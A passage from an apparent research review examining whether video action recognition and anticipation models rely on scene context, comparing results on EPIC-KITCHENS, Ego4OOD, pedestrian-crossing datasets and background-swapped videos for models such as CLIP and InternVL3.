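| EK100-com, InternVideo2 | 47.3% | 41.0% | 30.3% | 37.3% |

RCORE improves accuracy on unseen pairs in every row and reduces it on seen pairs. For kitchens with InternVideo2, it gains 7.0 points on unseen pairs and loses 6.3 on seen ones, so it raises overall accuracy only if more than about 47% of the clips show unseen pairs, and in the test set 56% do. Before Ahn and colleagues rearranged the data, only three of the 836 pairs in the filtered validation set were missing from training, and RCORE would probably lower overall accuracy on videos like those. For Sth-com with CLIP, RCORE raises overall accuracy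 if more than about 26% of the clips show unseen pairs.

The artificial examples and their penalty seem to cause most of the loss. They suppress common pairs, which helps only when the true answer is uncommon. On validation videos from Sth-com, this part alone raised accuracy on unseen pairs by 3.1 points and lowered it on seen pairs by 4.2. The frame-order part teaches the direction of a movement, which helps whether or not the pair is familiar. Alone, it raised accuracy on unseen pairs by 3.8 points, and in another comparison it also raised accuracy on seen pairs from 46.3% to 48.7%.

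Ahn and colleagues also report that RCORE relies more on frame order and predicts frequent pairs less often. Its training directly penalises the opposite behaviour, so these results mainly confirm that the training worked. The gain on unseen pairs is more independent evidence that the shortcut had been reducing accuracy. That gain also depends on how the answers are scored. Ahn and colleagues let the model choose among all possible pairs. Under the older rules, which allow only pairs that occur in the dataset and adjust the scores using test labels, RCORE's combined score on seen and unseen pairs was 0.4 points higher than C2C's (43.2 against 42.8).

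### New places

A new pair in a familiar kitchen is a narrow change, whereas in use a model has to handle different rooms, tools and habits at the same time. *Ego4OOD* (Vaseqi and Clark, 2026) tests this broader change with clips from Ego4D, a large collection of head-camera videos. It sorts 203 detailed activities into nine broad categories, such as food preparation and gardening, and divides 20,096 clips by filming location. A model is trained on seven locations and tested on the eighth.

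They also measured how different each location looks from the others. They clustered the features that a video network extracts from the clips, used the clusters to compute an average for each location, and scored the location by its distance from the others (the mean distance plus two standard deviations). The table compares this score with the accuracy of two models, a simple two-layer network and CIR, an earlier method that also learns from written descriptions of the clips.

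| Held-out location | Visual difference | Two-layer network | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 6.78 | 45.8% | 46.4% |
| Facebook Reality Labs office | 5.90 | 36.2% | 25.7% |
| Minnesota | 5.55 | 49.5% | 50.3% |
| United Kingdom | 5.33 | 65.4% | 63.3% |
| Saudi Arabia | 5.32 | 53.6% | 77.7% |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 5.31 | 52.1% | 51.9% |
| Italy | 5.30 | 52.0% | 52.7% |
| Japan | 5.25 | 77.7% | 77.3% |

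Vaseqi and Clark conclude that visually unusual places are harder. The three most unusual locations do have low scores, but the relationship is loose, with a correlation of about −0.5 for both models over only eight locations. The other five locations are almost equally unusual, yet CIR's accuracy on them ranges from 52% to 78%. Locations also differ in what people do there, not just in appearance. For example, the Indian videos contain an especially large amount of food preparation.

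Labels for the same action can also vary from clip to clip. Vaseqi and Clark chose broad categories because of problems they found in Argo1M, a larger test of the same kind with 60 verbs. Tearing a sachet is labeled "tear" in one Argo1M clip and "open" in another. A model could recognize the action correctly in such clips and still be marked wrong.

A model can learn that certain parts of a room go with certain activities, such as washing at a kitchen sink. According to Vaseqi and Clark, research on a method called EgoZAR found that such knowledge improves accuracy in places the model has already seen and reduces it in new ones. For example, the link between sinks and washing can mislead the model in a household that chops food beside the sink.

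The researchers didn't test whether background objects misled the model, and their accuracy figures can't show it. The office kitchens at Facebook Reality Labs have distinctive background objects and bright, even lighting. CIR's 25.7% accuracy there could mean that the objects suggested the wrong activity or that its features worked poorly under that lighting. To tell these apart, researchers would have to record which wrong categories the model chose and check whether they match the actions those objects appeared with in the other seven locations.

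## Do anticipation models fail in new kitchens, datasets and streets?

Anticipation models lose accuracy in new places, as recognition models do. In unfamiliar kitchens, five early networks lost at least half their accuracy at naming the next action. Eleven models that predict whether a pedestrian will cross the road also got worse when researchers tested them on a different dataset. It is much less clear that context objects caused these losses, because the place, the people, the camera and the mix of actions usually change together.

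### Verbs, nouns and actions in unseen kitchens

Damen and colleagues trained five networks on 28 kitchens and tested them on the seen and unseen sets of EPIC-KITCHENS, with a gap of one second. The first three in the table are recognition networks given the video before the action instead of the action itself. The next two come from earlier work on anticipation. The last two rows are baselines that ignore the video and always predict the most common label, either overall or for the hour of the day. All figures are top-1 accuracies in percent.

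| Method | Verb, seen | Verb, unseen | Noun, seen | Noun, unseen | Action, seen | Action, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stream network | 30.6 | 25.6 | 14.7 | 9.8 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Temporal Segment Network (TSN) | 32.5 | 24.9 | 16.7 | 9.6 | 7.5 | 2.9 |
| Temporal Relational Network | 31.4 | 24.1 | 15.8 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| Deep Multimodal Regressor | 26.5 | 24.8 | 10.4 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
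| Encoder-decoder | 29.4 | 22.5 | 16.1 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| Most common label | 22.5 | 22.3 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Most common label for the hour | 23.6 | 23.5 | 7.7 | 11.0 | 3.6 | 5.4 |

Whether accuracy fell more for nouns or verbs depends on the measure. TSN lost 42% of its noun accuracy and 23% of its verb accuracy, but in percentage points the losses were almost equal, at 7.1 for nouns and 7.6 for verbs. Always guessing the most common verb is right about 22% of the time in both sets, so much of the verb accuracy takes no skill. TSN's lead over always guessing the most common verb or noun shrank from 10.0 points to 2.6 for verbs and from 12.3 to 4.9 for nouns, so it lost a larger share of its lead on verbs.

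The loss on complete actions comes mostly from the losses on verbs and nouns. TSN kept 77% of its verb accuracy and 58% of its noun accuracy. If the two kinds of error were independent, it would keep about 44% of its action accuracy, but it kept 39%. New verb-noun pairs may account for some of the difference, because 35% of the action classes in the unseen set never occur in training, compared with 26% in the seen set.

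In the unseen kitchens, the rule based on the hour of the day predicted both nouns and actions better than all five networks, though, as before, it may benefit from the test labels. Always predicting the most common action also beat two of the networks, so these models had learned very little about the next action that applied in a new home.

The unseen set comes from only four people, so one person's habits can noticeably shift every score. Labeling also varies by participant, because participants described their own videos in their own words and chose which actions to mention. Damen and colleagues noticed that people narrated opening things more often than closing them. If one person mentions nearly every cupboard they close and another hardly ever does, the labels used as correct answers will differ between their kitchens, even if they cook the same way.

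### Missed objects or broken links?

The drop in noun performance could be a detection failure or an association failure. Another experiment by Damen and colleagues seems to point to association failure, because an object detector did about as well overall in unseen kitchens as in seen ones. They trained the detector on 326,298 boxes that annotators had drawn around objects in the training kitchens. Its mean average precision, a score that rewards correct detections and penalises false ones, was 28.1% in the seen kitchens and 28.6% in the unseen ones. In the unseen kitchens, it did worse on taps (73.8% to 59.8%) and onions (40.0% to 32.2%) but better on plates (66.2% to 84.9%) and knives (28.8% to 39.6%).

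But the detector learned what a pan looks like from boxes drawn around pans, while the anticipation networks had to learn from action labels alone which part of the picture mattered. Those networks may have learned to recognise particular families' pans, or the wall behind them. So although the detector shows that a network can learn to find kitchen objects in a new home, it doesn't show that the anticipation networks learned to do so.

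Recognition results from the same paper suggest that they didn't. When TSN could see the action itself, with the object usually in the person's hands, its noun accuracy fell from 40.1% in seen kitchens to 24.3% in unseen ones. It therefore kept 61% of its accuracy, about the same as the 58% it kept in anticipation. Naming an object in someone's hand requires no guess about what they will do next. If that alone becomes so much harder in a new kitchen, it could account for nearly all of the anticipation loss. (A recognition network can also guess the object from its surroundings, so part of its own loss may be association failure.)

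Appearance seems to be the main difficulty. With ordinary colour frames, the recognition version of TSN kept 59% of its noun accuracy in unseen kitchens. With optical flow, which records motion but not colour or texture, it kept 81%. Damen and colleagues conclude that flow transfers best to new environments. The comparison doesn't show whether the problem was the appearance of the handled object or of its surroundings.

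Miech and colleagues provide some evidence that links between successive actions still work reasonably well in other people's kitchens when the model is given the correct current action. They tested their transitional model on videos from four kitchens set aside for validation. The version that uses a table of which action follows which named the next noun correctly 30.7% of the time when given the true current action, but 12.1% of the time when a recogniser supplied it. *Domain Generalization using Action Sequences for Egocentric Action Recognition* (2025), a recognition paper, also relies on the idea that sequences of actions repeat across environments.

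This test isn't conclusive either. Someone who has just taken a knife will often use or put down the same knife, so the true label of the current action frequently contains the noun of the next action. The test also lacks a matching score for familiar kitchens, where the table might have worked even better. And the table links one action to another, while a context cue links a visible object to an action.

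Detection failure probably explains more of the noun loss, but this is an inference from separate experiments. A direct test would compare how often each visible object precedes each action in the two sets of kitchens. The boxes in EPIC-KITCHENS can't support this test, because annotators marked only the objects involved in an action. For example, they would have boxed an onion that someone was about to cut, but not one that stayed untouched while the person washed a cup.

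### Adding the transitional model

On the unseen test set, adding Miech and colleagues' transitional model to their direct predictor raised action accuracy from 6.1% to 7.2%, noun accuracy from 10.8% to 12.4%, and verb accuracy from 27.5% to 28.4%. The gain in actions is about 32 of the 2,939 clips, so it could easily be smaller or larger if the test set covered four different people.

The paper doesn't specify whether the 7.2% came from the transitional model that uses visual attributes or the one that uses the current action, so this gain may not come from the named objects and scenes. On the validation kitchens, both models added about the same amount (0.5 and 0.4 points).

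If the attribute version was used, describing the scene helped slightly in kitchens the model had never seen. That would be evidence against the idea that named context cues do more harm than good there. But the weights came from other kitchen videos, where pans and sinks have much the same uses, so we can infer little from this result about a cue like the border collie.

The combined model also held up fairly well in unseen kitchens compared with other models. It named 9.7% of actions correctly in seen kitchens, according to *Multi-Modal Temporal Convolutional Network for Anticipating Actions in Egocentric Videos*, so it kept 74% of its accuracy in unseen ones. Miech and colleagues give test scores with and without the transitional half only for the unseen set, so we can't tell whether that half explains the result.

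### Ego-OMG and the kitchen background

Most of what a head camera records in a kitchen is irrelevant to the next action. *Egocentric Object Manipulation Graphs* (Dessalene, Devaraj and colleagues, 2020) describes the model Ego-OMG, half of which is designed to filter this out. A network marks the object each hand is touching and the one that hand will touch next. A classifier then names these objects, up to four at a time. When someone is washing up, for example, the objects might include a plate in the left hand and a sponge the right hand is about to touch.

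Each such combination is a state, and the model represents the video as a sequence of states with consecutive repeats dropped. A graph links each state to the states that tend to follow it and to the actions that tend to occur during it. One network converts the states in the graph into lists of numbers, and another uses the sequence to predict the next action. The other half of Ego-OMG is an ordinary video network that processes the whole image, and a final layer combines the two predictions.

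In the EPIC-KITCHENS challenge, Ego-OMG came second in seen kitchens, with 16.0% of actions correct, and first in unseen kitchens, with 11.8%. The best earlier published method scored 9.9% in unseen kitchens. In *Forecasting Action through Contact Representations from First Person Video*, Dessalene, Devaraj and colleagues (2021) suggest that other methods rely heavily on visual appearance and fail when the objects look unfamiliar, whereas Ego-OMG's graph ignores the varied, cluttered background.

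The 2020 paper reports separate scores for the two halves, which allow a partial test of this:

| Part of Ego-OMG | Seen kitchens | Unseen kitchens | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video network | 15.5% | 9.8% | 63% |
| Object graph | 12.9% | 10.1% | 78% |
| Both | 19.3% | 13.1% | 68% |

The graph lost half as many points as the video network and was slightly more accurate in unseen kitchens, which fits the explanation. But if its main benefit were avoiding errors caused by a new background, adding it to the video network should help more in unseen kitchens than in seen ones. It added 3.8 points in seen kitchens and 3.2 in unseen ones, but as a share of the video network's accuracy, the gain was larger in unseen kitchens (33% against 24%), so the result again depends on the measure.

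The two halves also differ in how much video they use, which is unrelated to the background. The graph half uses 900 frames, while the video network uses the last 32. When Dessalene and colleagues lengthened the gap from one second to five on their validation videos, the video network's accuracy fell from 15.5% to 6.5%, but the graph's fell only from 12.8% to 9.1%. They had drawn those videos at random from the training set, so the kitchens were probably mostly familiar. The graph's accuracy therefore seems to fall less whenever recent visual evidence is weak, and a new kitchen may be just one such case. The 2020 paper attributes the model's success to the structure it captures over long periods.

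Word vectors may also help. The graph describes each object with numbers learned from text, and words with similar uses have similar numbers. The model can then apply what it learned about pans to a state involving a wok. Without these vectors, the graph's accuracy fell from 12.8% to 6.7%. The vectors would help in a new kitchen even if the background were blank.

The graph may have had an unfair advantage too, because it included states from the test videos as well as the training videos. It didn't contain the answers, but a model used in a home would not have this information in advance. The source of the two columns is also unclear. They are described as test results in the text but as validation results in the caption, and the combined scores are higher than those in the official challenge.

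The scores in the multi-modal temporal convolution paper show that a model can hold up just as well without ignoring the background:

| Model | Seen kitchens | Unseen kitchens | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling-Unrolling LSTM | 14.4% | 8.2% | 57% |
| Multi-modal temporal convolution | 15.4% | 8.9% | 58% |
| TempAgg | 16.6% | 10.1% | 61% |
| Direct predictor plus transitional model | 9.7% | 7.2% | 74% |
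| Ego-OMG | 16.0% | 11.8% | 74% |

Miech and colleagues' model kept as large a share of its accuracy as Ego-OMG did, although its direct predictor uses the whole image. Ignoring the background may still have helped Ego-OMG. A test could build the same graph from all visible objects instead of only the handled ones, and check whether accuracy drops more in new kitchens. The experiments in the 2020 paper vary the graph's word vectors, network layers and use of past states, but not which objects go into it.

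### EPIC-KITCHENS-100

Results for seen and unseen participants are harder to compare in the newer version of the dataset. The official leaderboard, which Wang and Xu reproduce, reports mean top-5 recall for all test videos, unseen participants and rare classes, but not for seen participants alone. The overall score can't be split into seen and unseen parts because the same action can count in both groups.

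The table below gives this recall for complete actions. The first three rows come from the 2021 temporal convolution paper, and the last is JFAA, the winning entry by Chu and colleagues.

| Method | All test videos | Unseen participants |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Rolling-Unrolling LSTM | 11.2% | 9.7% |
| Multi-modal temporal convolution | 11.0% | 12.2% |
| JFAA | 27.95% | 30.90% |

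Even random guessing scores higher on unseen participants, so the two columns, which average over different actions, can't be compared directly. For nouns, random guessing also rises, from 2.3% to 3.3%, and the temporal convolution model rises from 26.8% to 28.3%.

Models can still be compared with one another on the same two groups of videos. Rolling-Unrolling LSTM scores 13% lower on unseen participants than overall, while the temporal convolution model and JFAA both score 11% higher. If the hidden test set has stayed the same, recall on unseen participants has more than doubled since 2021, but overall recall has grown by about the same proportion. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that overall recall on this dataset rises with model size, but overall recall alone isn't enough to tell whether larger models depend less on familiar kitchens.

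Small differences in results on unseen kitchens are weak evidence. The temporal convolution paper tested its model with two sets of visual features. On the older dataset, the newer features raised accuracy from 14.9% to 15.4% in seen kitchens and left it at 8.9% in unseen ones. On EPIC-KITCHENS-100, they raised recall by 0.1 points overall and by 1.1 points on unseen participants. The first result might suggest that better features help only in familiar places, but the second suggests that they help more in unfamiliar ones.

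### From one dataset to another

Even the unseen kitchens were filmed with the same type of camera and labelled from the same list as the training data. A stricter test would be to train an action anticipation model on one dataset and run it unchanged on another, but published tests of this kind are hard to find. Researchers often report results on several datasets, but they retrain the model for each one, as Miech and colleagues did.

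One obstacle to testing a model on another dataset is that the labels don't match. A model trained on ActivityNet can predict "disc dog" but not "take onion". Even two kitchen datasets can divide actions differently, so a tester would have to decide which labels mean the same thing and drop the rest. The standard gap between the end of the observed video and the start of the action also differs between datasets.

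Recognition researchers have dealt with the label problem. *EgoPrompt* (2025) tested a recognition model trained on Ego4D on EPIC-KITCHENS, where it named 35.8% of nouns and 47.9% of verbs correctly. The same method trained on EPIC-KITCHENS scored 44.6% and 61.4%. A similar experiment should be possible in anticipation, at least for labels that the datasets share.

The closest test in kitchen video is *EMAG* (2024), which forecasts where a person's hands will be rather than which action comes next. It could therefore be trained on EPIC-KITCHENS and tested on Ego4D, and vice versa, without matching the datasets' action labels. After training on EPIC-KITCHENS, EMAG did 7.0% better on Ego4D than OCT, an earlier method. But a model can forecast that a hand will move to the left without predicting whether the person will pick up a cup or close a drawer.

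Other researchers have changed the camera view and kept the dataset. In *EgoExoLearn* (2024), a model anticipates the next verb and noun in one view, such as that of a head camera, using labelled training videos only from the other view, such as that of a camera filming the person from outside. This could help to separate the two kinds of failure. If people carry out the same tasks in both views, the links between objects and actions should stay roughly the same while the appearance of everything changes, so a loss of accuracy would mostly reflect detection failure. *Test-time Ego-Exo-centric Adaptation for Action Anticipation* (2026) also lets the model adapt to unlabelled video from the new view while it is running, so its results show how well a model can recover from the change rather than how well an unchanged model performs.

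### Pedestrians about to cross

Predicting whether a pedestrian will cross the road is a simpler anticipation task. The answer is only yes or no, so the labels match across datasets. In *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022) tested eleven models on two video datasets from car-mounted cameras. JAAD has 346 short clips, and PIE has six hours of continuous footage. They used two versions of JAAD, a small one with only the pedestrians whose behaviour annotators had described and a larger one that adds everyone else in view.

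| Dataset | Pedestrians | Number who cross | Share who cross | F1 score for always predicting "crossing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAAD, behaviour | 648 | 402 | 62% | 0.77 |
| JAAD, all | 2,580 | 490 | 19% | 0.32 |
| PIE | 1,842 | 512 | 28% | 0.43 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of predicted crossings that happen and the share of real crossings that the model predicts. The last column, calculated from the counts, shows how much the score depends on the dataset. Always predicting "crossing", which takes no skill, would score 0.77 on one version of JAAD and 0.32 on the other.

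Each model made its prediction from 16 frames. Gesnouin and colleagues gave more weight to the rarer class in training to compensate for the different class balances. They also removed car speed as an input because only PIE includes it.

Another advantage of leaving out speed is that models rely less on the driver's reaction to the pedestrian. Drivers often brake when they see someone about to step into the road, so a slowing car is a strong sign that a pedestrian will cross. That sign would be little use to a self-driving car, which needs the prediction to decide whether to brake. Some of this information may remain, because a pedestrian's outline grows more slowly in the picture when the car slows down. Gesnouin and colleagues did not measure how much any of the models benefited from this remaining information.

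#### Accuracy on the other dataset

All eleven models got clearly worse when Gesnouin and colleagues trained them on PIE and tested them on JAAD, or the reverse. Some did worse than random guessing based on class frequencies. Models that ranked high on one dataset lost their advantage on the other, and general video networks did about as well as models designed for pedestrians. The one exception was training on all of JAAD and testing on its behaviour version, which is a subset of the same dataset.

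In the drawer study, a score below chance was a sign that the model had relied on a misleading object. Here it is weaker evidence of that, because a model can also get a low F1 score by predicting "crossing" too rarely.

The paper shows the direct cross-dataset scores only in graphs, but gives exact figures for a milder test. For each test set, the researchers averaged the predictions of three copies of a model, one trained on each dataset. One of the three had therefore trained on the same dataset as the test. These are the results for the video network I3D:

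| Test set | AUC, trained on same dataset | AUC, average of three | F1, trained on same dataset | F1, average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| JAAD, all | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| JAAD, behaviour | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pedestrian who crosses than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. It doesn't depend on how common crossing is, so a different share of people crossing in the test set can't by itself explain the fall on PIE from 0.72 to 0.64.

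On the behaviour version of JAAD, I3D was barely better than chance even when trained on the same dataset. Averaging it with the other two copies raised its AUC, probably because those copies had learned from many more pedestrians. None of the eleven averaged models beat the F1 score of 0.77 that would result from always predicting "crossing", assuming that the test portion has the same class balance as the whole dataset.

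The difference between the two versions of JAAD suggests a shortcut that doesn't involve objects. The larger version adds 1,932 pedestrians, of whom only 88 (about 5%) cross, compared with 62% in the behaviour group. A rule that only identified a pedestrian's group would have an AUC of about 0.85 on the larger version, where I3D scores 0.76. Models aren't given the group, but the added people can be anywhere in the scene, so their size and position may indicate it. This clue would be useless within the behaviour group, which fits I3D's lower score of 0.56 there, though the smaller training set could also explain part of the gap.

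#### Confidence on the other dataset

A car needs to know how far it can trust a prediction. A model is well calibrated if its answers are right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. To measure this, Gesnouin and colleagues sort the $n$ predictions into groups $B_m$ by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

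Here $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct predictions in a group and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. Suppose a model is 90% confident in its predictions for 50 pedestrians and correct for 35 of them, and 60% confident for another 50 and correct for 30. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first group and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error is 0.10.

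Averaging the three copies of I3D raised its calibration error from 0.026 to 0.053 on PIE and from 0.054 to 0.097 on all of JAAD, but lowered it from 0.143 to 0.080 on the behaviour version of JAAD. Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration. On all of JAAD, two of the averaged models had almost the same AUC (0.70 and 0.71) but calibration errors of 0.03 and 0.22.

Correcting a model's confidence on familiar data did not help much on other data. Temperature scaling, which makes this correction using validation examples, had the lowest average error of six approaches (0.042) when the training and test data came from the same dataset. In the three-copy test, its error doubled to 0.085, and only I3D without pretraining did worse. The error of a method that treats the last layer's weights as uncertain fell from 0.070 to 0.042.

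#### Scene objects and posture

Gesnouin and colleagues report that models of every kind lost accuracy between PIE and JAAD, including two of the eleven, SPI-net and TrouSPI-net, that received no picture of the scene. These two worked from the pedestrian's posture, the distances between points on the body and the person's changing position in the frame. Scene objects therefore can't explain the whole drop, although image-based models may have learned to use zebra crossings, traffic lights or parked cars, which could mislead them on other streets.

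Posture and position can change between datasets too. PIE and JAAD differ in the pedestrians' height in pixels, their place in the picture, the lighting and the objects blocking the view. SPI-net and TrouSPI-net get their body points from a separate program, which may misplace a knee or an elbow when the person is small, poorly lit or half hidden behind a car, and this would be a detection failure. If people in one dataset more often stand at the kerb and then stay there, the same posture would predict something different, which would be an association failure. Gesnouin and colleagues did not separate these causes or test image-based models on the same pedestrian in front of different streets, so their scores don't show how much scene objects contributed to the drop.

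## Do large pretrained video models rely less on context?

Most of the models discussed so far learned about actions from a single labelled dataset. Newer systems first train on a much larger collection, such as captioned pictures from the web or a million hours of video. This should weaken cues that are accidents of one dataset, such as a banner behind the dogs at one disc dog competition, which is too rare on the web to matter much. But snow also appears with skiing on the web, so more data won't remove that link and may strengthen it.

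In recognition tests, the only kind so far, large pretrained models still often name the action that the scene suggests, although video-language models do so somewhat less than the others. Newer models score much higher on anticipation, but a model could score higher by using context better.

### Three kinds of pretrained model

An image-text model such as CLIP has one network for pictures and another for text. Training on captioned pictures brings the vector for each picture close to the vector for its own caption and moves it away from other captions. To classify a picture $x$, CLIP compares it with the text of every action label $k$ and picks the closest:

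$$\hat k=\arg\max_k\,\cos\bigl(u(x),w(k)\bigr).$$

Here $u(x)$ is the picture's vector and $w(k)$ is the label's. CLIP takes one picture at a time, so it can't see movement.

V-JEPA 2 is a video encoder, a network that turns video into lists of numbers called features. It learns without captions or labels. Training hides parts of a clip, and the model predicts the features of the hidden parts from the visible ones, which may come earlier or later in the clip. *World Models* (2026), a survey, puts its pretraining data at over a million hours of internet video. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction*, train an encoder called VANE to predict the future instead. It learns by solving

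$$\min_f\sum_{t=1}^{N-1} d\bigl(f(x_{\le t}),\,F(x_{t+1})\bigr),$$

where $f$ sees the frames up to time $t$, $F$ is a fixed image network that turns the next frame into features, and $d$ is the distance between prediction and target. In both methods, a model has to describe the room as well as the movement, because most of what it predicts is the room.

A video-language model feeds the output of a visual encoder and a question into a language model, which answers in words. Its answers can therefore also draw on what people write about boxing rings or ski slopes, whether or not the video supports it.

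### People on the wrong background

In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) compared these kinds of model on edited videos from the Human-centric Analysis Toolkit. Each video pastes a person from one Kinetics video onto the background of a different action, such as a person eating ice cream on a basketball court. They counted how often each model named the person's action and how often it named the background's.

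Slow-Only is an ordinary video classifier. CLIP and SigLIP2 are image-text models and were given only the middle frame. InternVL3 is a video-language model, tested with 8 billion and 78 billion parameters. It chose among five answers: the person's action, the action associated with the background and three random others. The other models were tested both with all 400 Kinetics labels and with five choices. The last column gives accuracy on the mimed actions in Mimetics.

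| Model | Choices | Person's action | Background's action | Mimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 400 | 11.7% | 26.2% | 6.3% |
| CLIP | 400 | 4.3% | 15.1% | 5.8% |
| SigLIP2 | 400 | 4.1% | 20.0% | 4.6% |
| Slow-Only | 5 | 35.8% | 55.4% | 57.6% |
| CLIP | 5 | 29.3% | 53.7% | 46.8% |
| SigLIP2 | 5 | 25.5% | 58.9% | 49.0% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion | 5 | 40.3% | 48.8% | 62.8% |
| InternVL3, 78 billion | 5 | 45.7% | 48.4% | 66.6% |

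Every model's output matched the action associated with the background more often than the person's action. InternVL3 came closest to an even split. Zhou and colleagues conclude that video-language models are biased towards the background, but less so than the other kinds of model.

One of the two rates can fall without the other rising, although they describe the rates as opposites. With 400 labels, CLIP named the background's action less often than Slow-Only did, but it also named the person's action less often, because about 81% of its answers matched neither. When CLIP did name one of the two, it chose the background's action 78% of the time, compared with 69% for Slow-Only. By this measure, CLIP relies more on the background, even though it makes fewer background errors.

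The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of training from those of input. CLIP and SigLIP2 received only a single frame from which to identify the action, so part of their disadvantage may come from the lack of motion information. InternVL3's lead over Slow-Only is harder to explain this way, since Slow-Only also receives several frames.

### The weather forecast

How often CLIP names the action from the background video instead of the person's action depends heavily on the background. When the background came from a video of someone presenting a weather forecast, CLIP answered "presenting weather forecast" 89.09% of the time and named the person's action 3.64% of the time. When the background came from a ballet or clarinet video, CLIP never named that video's action.

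| Source of the background | Names the person's action | Names the background's action |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting weather forecast | 3.6% | 89.1% |
| Decorating the Christmas tree | 4.6% | 75.4% |
| Cutting pineapple | 0.0% | 70.4% |
| Ice skating | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| Cleaning toilet | 0.0% | 68.1% |
| Dancing ballet | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| Playing clarinet | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| Washing feet | 10.9% | 0.0% |

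Zhou and colleagues explain that CLIP relies most on backgrounds that are distinctive and always appear with the same action. People play the clarinet both in concert halls and outdoors, so the setting is a weak cue to the instrument.

The rows come from the two extremes of 400 actions, and the samples may be small. The weather percentages, for example, are what 2 and 49 clips out of 55 would give. The toolkit removes the person but leaves objects in place, so several of the worst backgrounds still contain an object that the action requires, such as the tree or the pineapple. A weather map with no presenter still looks like part of a forecast, and a human given one frame and 400 labels might well choose the same answer. The zeros at the bottom don't necessarily show that the backgrounds had no effect on CLIP's predictions, because CLIP may have been unable to recognise the action without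 the clarinet.

### Larger models and more frames

Zhou and colleagues varied the size of InternVL3 and the number of frames separately. Giving the model more frames raised the share of answers naming the person's action, which was the correct answer, and lowered the share naming the action that fitted the background. Increasing its size from 8 billion to 78 billion parameters raised correct answers by 5.4 points but lowered background errors by only 0.4 points. Nearly all of the gain came from a drop in answers naming one of the three unrelated actions, from 10.9% to 5.9%.

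The benefit of extra frames may not carry over to anticipation, where they can only show more of what comes before the action, whereas in these videos they show more of the action itself. In the single-frame anticipation study, going from one frame to 16 added only about two points on furniture assembly when using images alone.

### Changing the network or the prompt

Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce the bias in two ways. First, they changed the Slow-Only classifier, trained from scratch on the 50 Kinetics actions that also appear in Mimetics. One version received only the person, cut out of the video. Another had two branches, one for the full video and one for the cut-out person, which it merged partway through. A third, called Weighted Focus, learned how much weight to give the person, by multiplying its features by

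$$M_{\text{weighted}}=(1+\alpha)M+(1-\alpha)(1-M),$$

where $M$ is 1 on the person and 0 elsewhere. At $\alpha=0$ both parts count equally, and at $\alpha=1$ the background disappears. They also trained each version with extra videos in which they had pasted the person onto an unrelated scene.

| Version | Ordinary videos | Person's action | Background's action | Mimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 49.9% | 9.6% | 23.4% | 6.9% |
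| Person only | 23.5% | 23.3% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Two branches, stacked | 51.5% | 12.8% | 19.8% | 8.3% |
| Weighted Focus | 52.0% | 12.8% | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| Slow-Only, extra pasted videos | 46.6% | 14.7% | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| Two branches, extra pasted videos | 43.0% | 23.2% | 8.6% | 10.9% |
| Weighted Focus, extra pasted videos | 23.9% | 22.5% | 1.9% | 10.1% |

Without extra videos, the two-branch and weighted versions made slightly fewer background errors and did slightly better on ordinary videos. The improvement on mimes was only about 7 to 10 of the 713 clips. Adding pasted videos had a larger effect but lowered accuracy on ordinary ones. Weighted Focus then scored almost the same as the version given only the person, so it had probably learned to ignore the background.

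Part of the gain could come from the network adapting to cut-out people, because the pasted training videos resemble the pasted test videos. The mime videos are unedited, so plain Slow-Only's rise from 6.9% to 10.2% on them is better evidence that the network uses movement more.

For video-language models, only the prompt was changed. When asked what action was being performed, GPT-4o mini named the person's action in 39.1% of clips and the action associated with the background in 51.4%. When told to watch only the person, it named the person's action in 40.9% and the background action in 47.0%. GPT-4.1 then wrote 20 prompts, seeing the results of each before writing the next. With the best one, which said to ignore where the video takes place, the figures were 46.7% for the person's action and 41.6% for the background action.

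With ten of the 20 prompts, GPT-4o mini named the person's action more often than the background's. But even with the best prompt, it chose the background's action in two out of five clips. Small changes in wording mattered a lot. Another prompt, like the best one, forbade any use of the background, but it scored 39.6% and 50.3%, about the same as with no instruction. The opposite instruction, to look only at the background, raised background answers by 1.6 points. The model seems to have limited control over which part of the picture it uses.

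### Scenes without the action

Video-language models can also use the scene to predict an action that nobody is performing. *MASH-VLM* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a snow-covered mountain with no one on it, which existing models describe as showing a person skiing or snowboarding. The models also use the action to predict the wrong scene, identifying a library as a boxing ring when people are boxing in it.

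The test measures both errors with 4,078 questions about 1,320 YouTube videos. In 719 videos, an action takes place somewhere unusual, and the other 601 show a scene without people. GPT-4-turbo supplied tempting wrong answers without seeing any video. For example, it listed likely actions for a scene given only the scene's name. The test therefore targets the associations that a language model already has from text.

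Bae and colleagues blame part of the problem on how a language model processes video. Its input is a sequence of small units called tokens, and attention lets each token take in information from others. They divide the video into spatial tokens, which average over time and mostly describe the layout, and temporal tokens, which describe how the frames change. Their model, MASH-VLM, stops the two kinds from attending to each other by adding $-\infty$ to the attention score between them, which makes the attention weight zero. It also changes the position numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence. Normally the spatial tokens are closer to the question than the temporal ones, so the model may give them more weight. MASH-VLM gives both kinds a second set of positions that are equally close to the text.

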